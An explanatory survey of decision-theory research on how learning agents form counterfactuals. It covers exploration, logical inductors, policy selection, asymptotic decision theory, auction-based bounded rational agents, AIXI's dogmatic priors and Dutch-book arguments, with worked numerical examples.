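The agent receives P, O and R and produces C. The environment then takes the action with the highest expected utility according to C, except in the small fraction of cases where E forces an action. P must describe the agent's behaviour accurately, even though that behaviour depends on P. Stiennon resolves this circularity with a fixed-point argument.

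An agent does well if, at every such fixed point, its expected utility is high and its distribution for the action it takes is close in total variation distance to the true distribution of U given that action. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The second condition covers only the action taken, so a false distribution for an untaken action counts against the agent only if it leads to a worse choice.

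In the most interesting cases, the agent can infer E from O with certainty. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the agent can learn from O both where it is and whether exploration will force an action. An agent that ignores O can use P to compute a conditional expectation for each side, because exploration gives each action some probability, but it finds the prize only half the time. An agent that updates on O knows where the prize is, but when it also learns that it will not explore, P gives probability zero to whichever side it will not take, and the expected utility of going there is again undefined. The agent needs to keep the information about the prize and discard the information about exploration, as Y was meant to do. This is easy when the two arrive separately, but a single observation may mix them.

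In the comments, one reader called exploration a hack in decisions that occur only once. In the usual multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses between slot machines, so a poor choice can be worthwhile if it improves later ones, but a one-time decision has no later choices to improve. The reader thought an agent should instead rely on the uncertainty it naturally has, before it finishes thinking, about what it will do. Another commenter agreed that exploration is a hack, but regarded the source of uncertainty as a separate question from how to form counterfactuals.

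### How early is early enough

Policy selection requires the designer to choose f, which is partly why Demski calls it a dirty trick. In its early state, the agent must know enough to choose a policy sensibly, but it must not yet know the facts that should not influence the choice. A slower f lets the agent handle weaker predictors and easier coins, but it delays learning. If f is the base-2 logarithm, the early state reaches day 100 only when n is about 10³⁰.

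The right moment also varies from problem to problem. In one of Demski's examples, a creator builds an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. If it decides from an early state in which its existence is still uncertain, it will choose to plant them. If the deductive process already lists facts that imply the agent exists, it has no reason to do so from that state. Demski also argues that the method fails Troll Bridge for any f that keeps growing, because the early state eventually finds the proof that crossing is bad.

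Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for muggings and weak predictors at the start and deciding immediately how to respond. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs are too poor for it to recognise such problems. Years later, Richard Ngo proposed a third state, which would run to day f(f(n)) and decide how to use the state of day f(n). *Predictable Exploration* had already considered a longer chain like this and noted that someone still has to choose the first stage to trust with any power.

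Martín Soto objected that adding stages to Ngo's proposal gives more protection against learning something too soon, but also gives more influence to a very ignorant state. He argued that no general solution is possible, because "too early" means having learned too little and "too late" means having learned too much. A designer could set the boundary correctly only by luck or by already knowing which facts matter. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), he also doubts that there is a fully satisfactory way to implement updatelessness. Demski would instead use human intuitions about which facts to ignore. He worries that ignoring too much could give control of an AI to entities that we do not think exist, while ignoring too little could lose opportunities to cooperate.

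A policy that is a good choice early on may not remain one. Demski's agent locks in its policy. A clever policy might consult the late state about which other policies would do better, but the chosen policy is not guaranteed to do so. *Open-minded updatelessness* considers agents that had not conceived of some relevant possibility when they made their commitments. When such an agent becomes aware of the possibility, it revises its prior to include it and re-evaluates its commitment using the revised prior.

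*UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a ten-part series, aims to adapt updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power. It begins with how much computation it takes to compare whole policies. With two possible observations and two actions at each of ten steps, an agent can face 1,023 different histories before an action, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies (about 10³⁰⁸).

No learner can do well in every environment that responds to its policy, even with faster computation. For any policy, some environment gives a good result to an agent that follows it exactly and a terrible result to every other agent. Diffractor concludes that progress requires restricting the class of environments to those where an agent can find out by experiment who is predicting it and which commitments benefit it. On this view, earlier work on updateless decision theory stalled because it put all of that information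 into the prior without explaining where the information came from.

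## Designs that do not condition on the agent's own action

An agent that selects policies early still learns a policy's value from the days when it used that policy, so it has to explore. The underlying obstacle, as Garrabrant says, is that untaken actions are not observable. Some designs therefore do not use expectations conditional on an action. They give each action its own prices, calculate outcomes from explicit models of the environment, or avoid evaluating untaken actions.

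### A set of prices for every action

In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen gives each trader a possible action in addition to the history of prices. The trader returns the orders it would place if the agent took that action, and the inductor runs the market once for each action. In the five-and-ten problem, this produces one list of prices for taking the five and another for taking the ten, each with its own price for "Uₙ > 0.9". The agent calculates its expected utility from each list and takes the bill for which it is higher.

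The agent no longer divides by zero, because its estimate for the ten is an ordinary expectation from the ten's own list. Small errors also stay small, because the agent never divides them by the action's probability. Easwaran suggested a similar approach that uses a separate probability function for each action.

Each day, the algorithm also recalculates every trader's wealth from the agent's past choices. For a day when the agent took the five, it counts only the orders that the trader returned when given the five as input. The prices for the actions taken therefore form a logical inductor, relative to traders with access to those actions.

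Suppose the agent has always taken the five. One trader uses the true rule and prices the utility at a tenth of the action it receives, which gives 0.5 for the five and 1 for the ten. Another prices it at 0.5 for the five and 0 for the ten. Their counted orders are identical, so they have made the same money, and the price for the ten depends on which of them started with more. If the second trader started with more, the agent keeps taking the five and nothing corrects the price. This is the wealthy trader's strategy again, with uncounted orders in place of cancelled bets.

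Benson-Tilsen offers the scheme as a natural baseline and expects it to suffer from spurious counterfactuals. Occasionally forcing the agent to take the ten would make the false orders count. But the list for the ten would then describe cases where the agent was forced to take it, which is misleading whenever the payoff depends on what others foresaw.

### Models that the agent can run

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) lets the agent check claims about untaken actions by calculation. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes its main component, the embedder, which is a function that takes a program for choosing actions and returns a payoff between 0 and 1, possibly with some randomness. Each embedder represents one theory of how the world responds to that program. In the five-and-ten problem, the true embedder returns 1 for a program that always takes the ten and 0.5 for one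 that always takes the five.

The agent starts with a finite list of embedders and a finite list of simple policies, such as "always take the ten". Each embedder has a maximiser, a program that follows whichever simple policy has the highest expected payoff under that embedder. On each day, the agent does the following:

1. It estimates what each embedder returns for the agent's own program. It discards the embedder if this differs from the inductor's estimate of the agent's real payoff by more than a tolerance, which shrinks towards zero. This step is the reality filter.
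2. It estimates what each remaining embedder returns for that embedder's maximiser.
3. It picks the embedder with the highest estimate and does what the maximiser would do.

The inductor has to learn the agent's payoff, at least to within a small interval, by the next day. If the payoff comes from running one of the embedders on the agent with fresh random bits, the two estimates in the first step converge for that embedder.

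Suppose the list contains the true embedder and a false one that returns 0.5 for the five and 0 for the ten. If the agent takes the five every day, both pass the filter, because both return the right payoff for the five. But the true embedder's highest payoff is 1 and the false one's is 0.5, so the agent follows the true one and takes the ten. The false embedder returns 0 for that action, but the agent gets 1, so the filter discards the false embedder.

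This design doesn't need a rule that forces the agent to take the ten. The inductor now bets on what the embedder returns for "always take the ten", and running the embedder on that program settles those bets, whatever the agent did that day. A wealthy trader who kept this estimate near 0 would lose money daily. A false embedder can still introduce a pessimistic estimate, but the third step ignores pessimistic embedders whenever a better offer passes the filter.

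If an embedder instead falsely predicts a high payoff for pressing a button, the agent keeps pressing it and getting less than predicted until the filter discards the embedder. The agent therefore still tries bad actions, but only those that look good according to some surviving embedder. The false predictions eventually run out if the list of embedders is finite, but may not if it is infinite. The write-up gives the example of a button that always delivers an electric shock and an infinite series of embedders. The first predicts one shock and then a payoff of 1 forever, the second predicts two shocks before the payoffs begin, and so on. However many shocks the agent has received, the next press still looks worthwhile according to some embedder.

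### One-boxing without forced trials

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the exploring agent takes both boxes, but ADT takes only box B if it learns to use the embedder for this problem. In the write-up's version, box B holds $1,000,000 multiplied by the market's probability that the agent takes only that box. The embedder inserts a policy both as the agent's choice and as the thing the predictor forecasts. "Always take only box B" is easy to forecast and gets $1,000,000, while "always take both" gets $1,000.

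The write-up states 90% confidence that ADT also gives the right answer in XOR blackmail. ADT does not pay in counterfactual mugging, and it optimises each choice separately, so it does not handle sequences of choices naturally.

The original ADT paper guaranteed good behaviour only under much stricter conditions. For example, every policy had to settle on a single probability distribution over actions. According to the write-up, these conditions excluded most games one could define, and even predicting a sequence of bits.

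### The evil problem

Checking untaken actions by calculation can also mislead an agent. In the "evil" problem, which the write-up credits to the forum user drnickbone, an agent chooses between a blank box and a shiny one that is itself worth $10. A predictor works out which box one particular decision theory would choose and puts $1,000 in the other. Only users of that theory always find their box empty, but the problem still counts as fair by the original paper's definition because anyone who takes a given box gets the same payoff, whatever their reasoning.

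Suppose the predictor targets the maximiser, which takes the shiny box on a share s of days. The money is in the blank box on those days, so "always take the blank box" earns an average of 1,000s, and "always take the shiny box" earns 1,000(1 − s) + 10. If either figure were predictably higher, the maximiser would choose that box and the money would move to the other. The figures balance at s = 0.505, where each policy is worth $505. The maximiser itself gets only the shiny box's own value on 50.5% of days, or about $5.05. (The write-up gives $502.50 and $5.025, which do not quite balance the two boxes.)

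After any day, the maximiser can correctly calculate that the untaken box held $1,000, but it wrongly treats that money as something it could have had. A learner that recorded only what each box paid when taken would find that the blank one pays nothing and the shiny one pays $10, and would earn $10 a day.

The original paper included a theorem that a maximiser does at least as well in the long run as every policy on its list. The evil problem contradicts this in the write-up's setting, because "always take the blank box" earns a hundred times as much as the maximiser. In the comments, the author agreed that the problem does not arise in the original setting, where agents choose probabilities directly, but a simpler counterexample does.

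In the simpler case, the agent has to make the same move as an opponent who draws moves from the agent's own probability distribution. The policies "always left" and "always right" both get 1. The original paper's version of the maximiser divides its choices equally between equally good policies, so the players match half the time and the maximiser gets 0.5. The proof assumed that policies with equal payoffs lead to the same behaviour, which one of ADT's inventors accepted was an error.

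The write-up suggests a stricter definition of fairness. An embedder is regret-free if its own maximiser eventually does at least as well in it as any other embedder's maximiser would. The evil problem is not regret-free, because an agent that falsely believes only the blank box pays would earn $505. If the predictor instead targets whoever is choosing, the problem is regret-free, because everyone gets $0 or $10. The author considers even this definition inadequate, because some regret-free environments could still systematically punish a different decision theory.

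### Chicken and the 2018 conjecture

The write-up includes the conjecture that if every embedder on the list is regret-free, ADT does at least as well in the long run as the maximiser for any embedder that keeps passing the filter. The main difficulty came from the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each swerves or goes straight. A driver gets a payoff of 0.8 for swerving, 1 for going straight if the other driver swerves, and 0 if they crash.

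*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* argues that an ADT agent playing chicken against a copy of itself crashes. The agent can use an embedder called the spoofer, which makes the other driver think it faces whatever policy the agent inserts. If the agent inserts "always go straight", the other driver learns to swerve, so going straight seems to have a payoff of 1. Both drivers reason this way, so they both go straight and crash.

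The write-up's reply is that the filter would discard the spoofer, because an agent that crashed every day would receive 0 while the spoofer would still return about 1 for it. One of ADT's inventors answered that an embedder could give the agent's own program a different payoff from a program that always goes straight, even if the two behave identically. Such an embedder would pass the filter, but the original paper excluded it by requiring similar payoffs for similar behaviour.

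A second version of the game survives this exchange. Its list contains two embedders:

- The copying embedder gives the inserted policy to both drivers. Swerving 90% of the time is then best, and pays 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81.
- The delusion embedder gives the inserted policy to one driver only. The other driver is the ADT agent itself.

The copying embedder and the delusion embedder both pass the reality filter, because they describe the same game when the agent inserts itself. If the agent always used the copying embedder, it would swerve 90% of the time, and the delusion embedder would give 0.9 for going straight. If it always used the delusion embedder, the market's estimates would settle where both actions yield 0.8, and the copying embedder would give slightly more.

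The agent ends up using the copying embedder on 90% of days and the delusion embedder on the other 10%, and the market cannot predict which days are which. The other driver swerves 81% of the time overall, so each embedder offers 0.81. But both drivers run the same program, so they use the delusion embedder on the same days and crash on those days. The average payoff is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, less than the 0.8 they would get by always swerving. The author was moderately sure that this is the only stable outcome, but had no proof.

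A similar instability can arise in Agent Simulates Predictor. Suppose the list also contains an embedder that keeps the real forecast of the agent and changes only its choice. If q is the market's probability that the agent takes only box B, taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000 under this embedder, which exceeds the other embedder's $1,000,000 when q is above 0.999. By the same reasoning, the agent would take both boxes on about one day in a thousand. This would cost it only about $1,000 a day, but it would not always follow the embedder that leads to one-boxing.

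The conjecture was still open when the write-up appeared, because its author could not show that the delusion embedder is regret-free. An attempted proof had also failed because it relied on conditional contracts, in which a trader bets on what an embedder would return if the agent chose it. The price of such a bet can differ from the unconditional estimate.

*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) then reported that chicken refutes the conjecture as first stated, and proposed a new filter to repair it. The delusion embedder returns 0.81 when the agent inserts "go straight", but 0 when the agent inserts itself and looks only at the days when it uses that embedder. The filter discards embedders for which these two figures differ.

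The conditional expectation is used again here, and a wealthy trader could distort it. The new filter therefore multiplies each difference by the probability that the agent makes the choice in question. This cancels the division by a small probability that makes the expectation unreliable for unlikely choices, so a meaningless value for such a choice has almost no effect. In chicken, the product is 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081, so the delusion embedder fails once the tolerance is below 0.081.

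The post proves that, with this filter and a similar change to the reality filter, the agent's average shortfall against the maximiser for the true embedder tends to zero. This holds if the true embedder is on the list and passes both filters, and if the inductor's estimates of the agent's and the maximiser's payoffs are right on average. The post says that the true embedder does not pass the second filter by default, though in the known toy examples some equally accurate embedder appears to.

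The proof also requires the list to be finite. If the list grows, it is hard to guarantee that the true embedder keeps passing as the tolerance shrinks. The post leaves open whether any computable rate of shrinking is slow enough.

A commenter on the post knew of no case in which the repaired agent beats an ordinary logical-inductor agent. The inductor's conditional expectations, treated as an embedder, always pass both filters, and any other embedder that passes can differ from them only about actions it does not recommend. The commenter also thought the maximiser was a poor standard, because it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor cannot foresee exploration. The filter that prevents the crashes in chicken may therefore also remove ADT's advantage in Agent Simulates Predictor.

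### Promises that count only when the agent follows them

Oesterheld and colleagues use no counterfactual payoffs. In their setting, the reward of an option the agent does not take is undefined. Each day, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. Each hypothesis likewise recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The hypotheses can be, for example, all programs that run within some time limit.

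A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions. First, it must not overestimate its reward. If it estimates eₜ on day t and receives reward rₜ, the average of eₜ − rₜ must not stay above any positive number in the long run.

The second condition applies to hypotheses that promise more than the agent's estimate on infinitely many days. The agent must test each one by taking the option it recommends, and the results must justify rejecting it. A hypothesis's record is the sum of rₜ − hₜ over the test days so far, where hₜ is its promise. This record must tend to minus infinity along the days when the agent rejects the hypothesis.

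Either condition alone is weak. For example, an agent that always takes the five and estimates 0 never overestimates. Together, the conditions rule this agent out. Whenever an agent follows the hypothesis "take the ten, and expect 1", the reward is exactly 1, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0. The agent may therefore reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and must estimate 1 on all but finitely many days. Since it may not overestimate, its average reward must also tend to 1, so it must take the ten on nearly all days.

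The wealthy trader has no counterpart here, because a hypothesis cannot claim that the ten is worthless. It can recommend the five and promise 0.5, but this does not lower any value promised for the ten. To outbid a hypothesis that promises 1 for the ten, it would have to promise at least as much for the five, and it would then lose every time the agent followed its recommendation.

The same approach handles what Oesterheld and colleagues call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. One option pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent with perfect knowledge of both values would contradict itself, because whichever option it chose, the other would be worth more. The criterion requires the agent to earn at least 1/2 on average, so it takes the first option on nearly all days. In the evil problem, a hypothesis that recommends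 the shiny box and predicts a reward of $10 (suitably rescaled) is always right, so the agent earns at least $10 a day on average, about twice what the maximiser gets.

### The auction

An auction produces an agent that meets both conditions. Each day, every hypothesis bids its promise or its whole wealth, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward. On day n, each hypothesis i also gets the allowance described earlier, 1/(n × i²).

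Suppose there are only two hypotheses in the five-and-ten problem. The first recommends the five and promises 0.5, and the second recommends the ten and promises 1. Both start with nothing, and the first wins the tie on day 1.

| Day | Bid for the five | Bid for the ten | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | five |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | five |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | five |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.458 | five |
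| 5 | 0.5 | 0.521 | ten |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | ten |

On day 5 the second hypothesis can afford a winning bid for the first time. It pays 0.521 and collects 1, so from day 6 it can bid its full promise. It then pays 1 and collects 1 every day, and the agent never takes the five again.

Total bids can exceed total rewards by at most the total allowance, because apart from allowances, hypotheses gain only the rewards and lose only their bids, and their wealth never falls below zero. By day 1,000,000 the total allowance is about 24, so the agent's average overestimate is at most about 0.000024. The second condition holds because each hypothesis receives an unlimited allowance over time. If the agent keeps rejecting a hypothesis, that hypothesis must have too little wealth to bid what it promises, which means it has lost an unlimited amount in its tests.

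If hypothesis i gets no allowance until after day i, only finitely many hypotheses can bid on any given day, so the auction does not have to run infinitely many programs at once.

### Options with unpredictable payoffs

Another theorem covers options with random payoffs. If the rewards are independent draws and an efficient program can compute their expected values, then in the long run the agent's average reward is almost surely at least the average of those values.

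The theorem also has a version for payoffs that are fixed but too hard to predict. Suppose that on day t the agent can take either a known amount xₜ or the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π. If a hypothesis recommends the known amount and promises xₜ, the promise is always met, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least xₜ. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the choice of test days is unrelated to the digits, the digit averages 0.5 over the tests, and this hypothesis's record grows without limit. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.49 too. The same argument works for any promise below 0.5.

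Since the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it has to earn the larger of 0.5 and xₜ on average. If it cannot predict the digits, it can do this only if, on nearly all days, it takes the digit when xₜ is below 0.5 and the known amount xₜ when xₜ is above 0.5. The digits have to look random to any program with the agent's own computing power, because the agent decides when to run the tests. That they do is unproved, as it is for the exploration trigger.

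### How these tests differ from forced exploration

Unlike ε-exploration, the auction tests a hypothesis only when it predicts a higher reward than the agent could otherwise expect. In the table, the agent stops taking the five after day 4, whereas an agent with ε at 0.01 would keep taking it on one day in a hundred forever.

If the best available reward is below 1, however, the tests never end. For any action that is always available, there is a simple hypothesis that recommends it and promises a reward of 1. Suppose the best option gives 0.6, and the first hypothesis on the list promises 1 for an option that gives 0. The hypothesis has to bid at least 0.6 to win, and it loses its whole bid each time. Its allowance over the first million days is about 14.4, enough for at most about 24 tests. The fraction of days spent on these tests falls to zero, as in density-zero exploration, but the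 number of tests grows without limit. The agent would have to keep trying the worthless option even if it were fatal.

The tests can also be predictable, whereas forced exploration fails if traders can predict it. In the auction, a hypothesis triggers its own test by outbidding the others, so it cannot make false promises only on days when they won't be tested.

The earlier result that these agents learn to take only box B depends on a predictor that can foresee the tests. A predictor with too little computing power to run the auction might leave box B empty, and a hypothesis that promised $1,000,000 for taking only that box would then lose its money.

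The agent needs the promises because it may test policies on unrepresentative days. Suppose it can take a reward of 0.2 or 0.4 on poor days and 0.6 or 0.9 on rich days. One policy always takes the larger reward, and another takes the smaller reward when both exceed 0.5. If the agent tests the first policy only on poor days and the second only on rich days, their average rewards are 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. With promises, the first policy can promise 0.4 on a poor day and 0.9 on a rich day, and the agent compares the policy's rewards with what it promised.

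Choosing the test days at random would also remove the bias, as in a randomised trial. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can almost always randomise in practice, but they do not want a theory of rational choice to depend on it. Their other objection concerns regret, the gap between what an agent earned and what the best alternative would have earned. Learning theorists often require average regret to tend to zero, and random choice makes this possible even against an adversary. Oesterheld and colleagues give a version of Newcomb's problem in which pursuing that goal is harmful. If p is the probability that the agent takes the first option, that option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more than the first.

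| p | First option | Second option | Agent's expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent that minimises regret never takes the first option and earns the lowest possible reward. A deterministic agent that meets the criterion would earn at least 0.75 on average, because the first option yields 0.75 whenever such an agent takes it. A causal decision theorist could object that the agent still gives up 0.25 every day. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that the rational choice in Newcomb's problem is controversial, and say only that requiring an agent to minimise its reward seems undesirable here.

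Their guarantees concern averages over all days, so the agent can still choose badly on a sparse set of days. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list recommends the five and promises 1 only on days that are powers of two. It loses 0.5 each time the agent follows it but receives an allowance of about 0.69 between one such day and the next. If it wins ties against the hypothesis that promises 1 for the ten, it can make the agent take the five on those days forever. Garrabrant's schedule for exploring on every efficiently computable set of days was meant to prevent this kind of failure.

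The criterion also does not require an agent's estimates to be consistent with one another, although the prices in a logical inductor eventually are. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could ensure consistency. They conjecture that one could use a logical inductor with pseudorandom exploration to build an agent that meets the existing criterion.

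## Whether conditionals learned by exploration are counterfactuals

An exploring agent learns what it receives on days when it takes an action, then uses that figure to estimate what it would receive if it took the action today. A weak predictor or a troll can make the two amounts differ. Researchers still disagree about whether an agent can find anything better than the conditional expectation, and whether it would be rational to use it.

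### What only a trial can show

One reason to treat conditionals learned by exploration as counterfactuals is that, in ordinary probability theory, an agent that supposes an action happens and conditions on it gets exactly the beliefs it would have if it learned that the action had happened.

A second reason comes from environments without any pattern. Suppose a machine has four levers, and a table has a separate entry for each lever that sets whether it pays 0 or 1. After the agent has pulled three levers, 14 of the 16 possible tables are ruled out, and the remaining two disagree about the fourth lever. The agent can learn what that lever pays only by pulling it. Nearly all bandit algorithms therefore sometimes pull levers that look worse than the best one so far.

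In such an environment, trials are the best evidence available even when they mislead. For example, a lever might shock only someone who pulls it as an experiment. An agent that cannot see the mechanism and has only ever pulled the lever as an experiment can reasonably expect a shock whenever it pulls it.

But people often predict the results of things they have never tried. An engineer can design a new kind of bridge and be confident that it will stand, because physics has short rules that cover many cases. Suppose a machine has 1,000 levers and lever k pays a + bk cents. If lever 10 pays 25 cents and lever 20 pays 45, then b is 2 and a is 5, so lever 700 should pay 1,405 cents. The agent has a counterfactual for lever 700 without having pulled it, because the rule is much shorter than a table with 1,000 entries.

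The same two trials also fit a rule with an exception, such as "lever 700 gives a shock". Logic alone cannot rule out the exception, so the agent has to assume that the world is regular. People have good grounds for assuming this about physics. They also have help that an isolated agent lacks. Parents warn children about hot stoves, evolution has given them some useful instincts, and for most of history no individual's mistake could destroy everyone else.

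Short rules matter even more for sequences of actions. If exploration forces an unusual action on 1% of steps, a run of ten particular unusual actions comes up about once in 10²⁰ attempts. An agent would practically never see such a run, so it could not rely on trials to learn the result, but it could work it out from a rule for single steps.

The rule relating actions to payoffs in the five-and-ten problem is short, so the right answer seems obvious. Problems with predictors are harder, because the agent has to know which other computations would change along with its own. It is unclear whether mathematics is regular enough for an agent to learn this the way people learn physics.

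### AIXI, which takes actions as inputs

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical ideal of a reinforcement learner, considers every environment in a very large class of programs, gives shorter programs more prior weight, and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward. Each program takes AIXI's actions as input and returns observations and rewards. Each program therefore specifies observations and rewards for every sequence of actions, including those AIXI never takes, so AIXI never has to divide by the probability of its own action.

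Benson-Tilsen's scheme, which runs the market once for each action, has the same feature, but nothing in it favours the correct belief about an untaken action. AIXI can still favour the shorter hypothesis. *Musings on Exploration* argues that AIXI therefore penalises an irrational fear of one action, because the hypothesis behind that fear needs an extra law that applies only to that action. If the law takes 20 bits to describe, the hypothesis's weight falls by a factor of about a million.

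The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so an unfortunate choice of language can remove this protection. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter construct what they call the dogmatic prior, which can make AIXI follow any computable policy π. Let ξ be a standard mixture of environments. A further environment ν behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but pays nothing for ever after the agent first departs from it. The new prior is

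ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

This prior still gives every environment some weight. But as long as AIXI follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so experience never changes their relative weights. If all values lie between 0 and 1, departing from π is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099 when ε is 0.01, because it is worth nothing under ν. AIXI would therefore stay with a policy it expects to bring 0.5, even if another would bring 1. It would depart only if it expected almost nothing from π. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves a similar result by giving each environment a heavily weighted twin that punishes any departure.

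The dogmatic prior works much like the wealthy trader, since a false belief about an action prevents the trial that would refute it. Forcing the agent to take the action once would correct a false belief, but would be disastrous if the belief were true. *Musings on Exploration* accepts some risk of a bad prior as the lesser evil, and suggests that the agent consult a human early on. It argues that most false fears will probably fade later, because a dangerous world usually differs from a safe one in other ways that the agent can test. For example, small nuclear tests in uninhabited areas show how dangerous a large arsenal would be.

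A commenter on the post replied that whether an environment contains a trap depends on how we divide up our uncertainty. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell otherwise, while action B gives even odds. If this is a single random environment, A is the better choice. If it is a mixture of environments, each with fixed results, A is a trap in some of them. The commenter concluded that designers can aim for an agent that does best by their own beliefs, but not for one that is almost certain to survive every trap.

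### Putting the agent back into its world

AIXI gets its counterfactuals from being outside its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out a drawback of this. AIXI considers only environments that a program can approximate from below. No program can approximate AIXI itself in this way, so AIXI does not consider any world that contains another AIXI.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its actions and observations as one sequence and judges each action by conditioning on that action. Its prior gives every finite sequence a positive probability, so the conditional probabilities are always defined, even without exploration.

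Joint AIXI treats its own action as evidence about the environment. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. The first gives an action probability 0.9 and predicts a reward of 0 if the agent takes it. The second gives the action probability 0.1 and predicts a reward of 1 if the agent takes it. An agent that treats the action as an input keeps the weights equal and expects a reward of 0.5. Joint AIXI conditions on the action, which shifts the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, so it expects a reward of 0.1.

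Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail to learn even an environment that returns each action as the reward. The failure requires an uncomputable sequence of actions chosen to defeat it, and they do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. If its predictions are rescaled so that the probabilities of the next symbol add up to 1, joint AIXI learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever actions it takes. They doubt that this result extends to random environments, but leave the question open.

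They also describe a mixture that turns each hypothesis into an environment before combining them. Considering an action then leaves the weights unchanged, so the expected reward in the example is again 0.5. They give the most praise to reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses can query an oracle about programs that use the same oracle. Reflective AIXI can consider worlds containing agents like itself, but it still assumes unlimited computing power.

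### Whether exploration is a hack

One reader of *An environment for studying counterfactuals* called exploration a hack in one-time choices and thought that an agent's natural uncertainty should be enough. Another commenter asked why nearly all bandit algorithms then need exploration to correct estimates that are too low. The answer was that those algorithms are gathering information for later rounds.

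Whether exploration is worthwhile depends on the number of rounds. Suppose that each day an agent can take either a certain $5 or a second bill, which it thinks has a 10% chance of being worth $10 every day and is otherwise worthless. Trying the second bill once brings $1 on average, which is $4 less than the certain option. If the bill is good, the agent gains an extra $5 on each later day, so the trial adds $0.50 per later day on average. The trial is therefore worthwhile if more than eight days remain after it, but not if the choice occurs only once.

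This agent explores because of the value of information, without a rule forcing it to. But if it were certain that the second bill was worthless, it would never try that bill, however many days remained.

An agent's ordinary uncertainty about what it will do keeps the conditional expectation defined, but the wealthy trader could still hold the price for the ten-dollar bill at a false value while the market was quite unsure which bill the agent would take.

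*Musings on Exploration* raises an objection that also applies to repeated choices. AIXI's policy is by definition the best one according to its present beliefs, and it already includes any experiments that seem worthwhile, so adding forced trials can only lower its expected utility. The post predicts that an agent able to edit its own code would remove the exploration rule as it matured, and in this sense exploration is reflectively inconsistent.

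However, the agent's expectation can be wrong if its beliefs are wrong. If the wealthy trader keeps the agent taking the five, the agent thinks the ten is worthless and expects forced trials on 1% of days to cost it five cents a day. It would therefore have a reason to remove the rule that forces these trials, even though they would eventually raise its income from $5 to nearly $10 a day.

One commenter on the post doubted that an agent would always remove the exploration rule. If exploration is useful and the agent can recognise this, the agent has a reason to keep the rule. The chicken rule is an even clearer case, because the agent may be unable to reason about its alternatives without it, even though the rule never has to fire. Another commenter defended exploration rules on practical grounds, since calculating the ideal experiments can take far more computing time than following a simpler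 rule.

### A bet on the difference

Abram Demski argues that an agent is vulnerable to a Dutch book if its counterfactual expectation for an action differs from its conditional expectation.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) makes a related argument. A buyer may pay $1 for one of two boxes, or buy neither. A predictor who is right 75% of the time has put $3 in each box that it predicted the buyer would not take. The forum discussion *How does this allow extracting money from CDTheorists?* explains the two valuations. The expected contents of a box, conditional on buying it, are 0.25 × $3 = $0.75. A causal decision theorist instead uses an unconditional estimate, because buying a box cannot change what is in it. At least one box always contains $3, so the estimates for the two boxes add up to at least $3, and one of them must be at least $1.50.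 The causal decision theorist therefore pays $1 for a box worth $0.75 on average.

This buyer might be lucky, but Demski wanted a guaranteed loss. *Dutch-Booking CDT* gave his first version of the argument. In his later version, an agent will take some action with probability 0.1. Its conditional expectation for the action is 4, but its counterfactual expectation is 9.

1. Before the agent decides, a bookmaker offers a contract. If the agent takes the action and receives utility U, the contract pays 9 − U. If the agent does something else, the contract is void.
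2. The agent values the contract with its conditional expectation, which gives 0.1 × (9 − 4) = 0.5. It buys the contract for 0.2.
3. While the agent is deciding, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for 0.1. The agent now uses counterfactual expectations. If it takes the action, it expects the contract to pay 9 − 9 = 0. If it does anything else, the contract is void.
4. The agent therefore sells, whatever it decides to do. It has lost 0.1 and has nothing to show for it.

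The agent learns nothing between the two trades, and the bookmaker uses only numbers that the agent also knows. If the two expectations were equal, the contract would be worth 0 at the start and the agent would not pay for it.

The argument requires the action to have a positive probability. The contract's initial value is the probability of the action multiplied by the gap between the expectations. With a gap of 5 and a probability of 0.001, the contract is worth only 0.005. If the probability is zero, the contract is sure to be void, so the agent would not buy it at any positive price. The bookmaker could pay the agent to accept the contract and later charge for cancelling it, but the agent could keep the payment and avoid the action. The argument therefore allows a large disagreement about a rare action, since the agent can lose only a little, and it allows any disagreement about an action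 the agent is certain not to take.

### Where the probability comes from

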